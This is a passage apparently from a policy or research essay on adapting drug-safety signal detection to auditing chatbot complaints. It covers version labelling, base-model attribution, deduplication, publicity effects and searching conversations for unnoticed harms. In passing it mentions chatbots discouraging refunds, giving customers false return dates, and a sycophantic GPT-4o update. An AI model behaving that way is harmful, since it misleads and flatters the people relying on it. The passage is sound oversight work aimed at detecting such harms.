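Reports need to identify the model version because several versions can share a product name. OpenAI released five major updates of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, and a complaint about "GPT-4o" could refer to any of them. Suppose that 5% of all chatbot complaints concern refunds, and that the retailer's chatbot received 100 complaints before an update, two of them about refunds, and 100 afterwards, 18 of them about refunds. The PRR is 0.4 for the old version and 3.6 for the new one. If the reports don't distinguish the versions, the PRR is 2.0, which obscures when the problem began and how serious it is.

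The name of the base model matters because the base may be the source of a harm. If ten shops' chatbots all discourage refunds and share a base, the auditor should test the base first. Incident researchers don't usually record that link. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, connects each incident to the company that provided the AI system and the company that used it, but its main analysis doesn't connect incidents to the maker of an underlying general-purpose model.

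Even with perfect labels, there would be too few reports, because detecting a signal usually takes at least three. The AI Incident Database has fewer than half as many incidents as there are public fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone, and most fine-tunes will never appear in it.

### Which drug-safety remedies would transfer?

Counting only health professionals' reports worked well for tenofovir, but it can discard reports of real harms. All 22 osteonecrosis cases for glutamine, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, came from consumers, so the restriction removed that signal completely and would have hidden a real harm if the consumers were right. For chatbots, it would be better to select reports by their evidence than by the sender's occupation, and to count only those that include the full conversation.

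Conversations would also make duplicate reports easier to remove. Drug researchers have to guess from dates and countries whether two reports describe the same patient, whereas two screenshots of the same conversation contain the same words. An auditor could therefore count a thousand reposts of one shocking answer as a single case.

Cutroneo and colleagues recommend detecting the effect of publicity by tracking a ratio over time and comparing it before and after the news. This should work for models if the provider publishes the date of every update. A rise in complaints suggests a real change if it begins with an update, and publicity if it begins with a viral post. Auditors could also compare countries, as Qi and colleagues did, since a lawsuit or news story in one country may have little effect on complaints in another. Complaints about slow loading or late deliveries could serve as negative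 controls, because fine-tuning shouldn't affect them.

Regulators could require providers to disclose the missing number of users. California's collision reports are informative largely because companies must also report the miles driven. A provider could similarly publish how many conversations users had with each version each month, which would reveal nothing about customers or training data.

User reports don't reveal harms that users don't notice. To find those, someone has to search the conversations without waiting for a complaint. OpenAI has language models look through past ChatGPT conversations for users who become more upset or discouraged, then judge whether the chatbot's behaviour contributed. It does this only where users' settings allow the company to use their data. This method can find unreported harm, but it would not flag a customer who accepts a false return date without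 getting upset. To find errors like that, the retailer could compare a random sample of its chatbot's refund answers with its refund policy.

A complaint may be most useful as a source of test prompts. A customer's conversation can supply the question that brings out the harmful behaviour, and the auditor can send that question to the chatbot and the base model a few hundred times each. It then matters much less whether a lawyer, a competitor or an angry customer sent the complaint.

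Such a test requires access to the version the customer used. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within five days, so an outsider who read about it a week later could no longer test it in ChatGPT. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied were reported after an average delay of 170 days. Providers would need to keep withdrawn versions available to auditors for at least that long.
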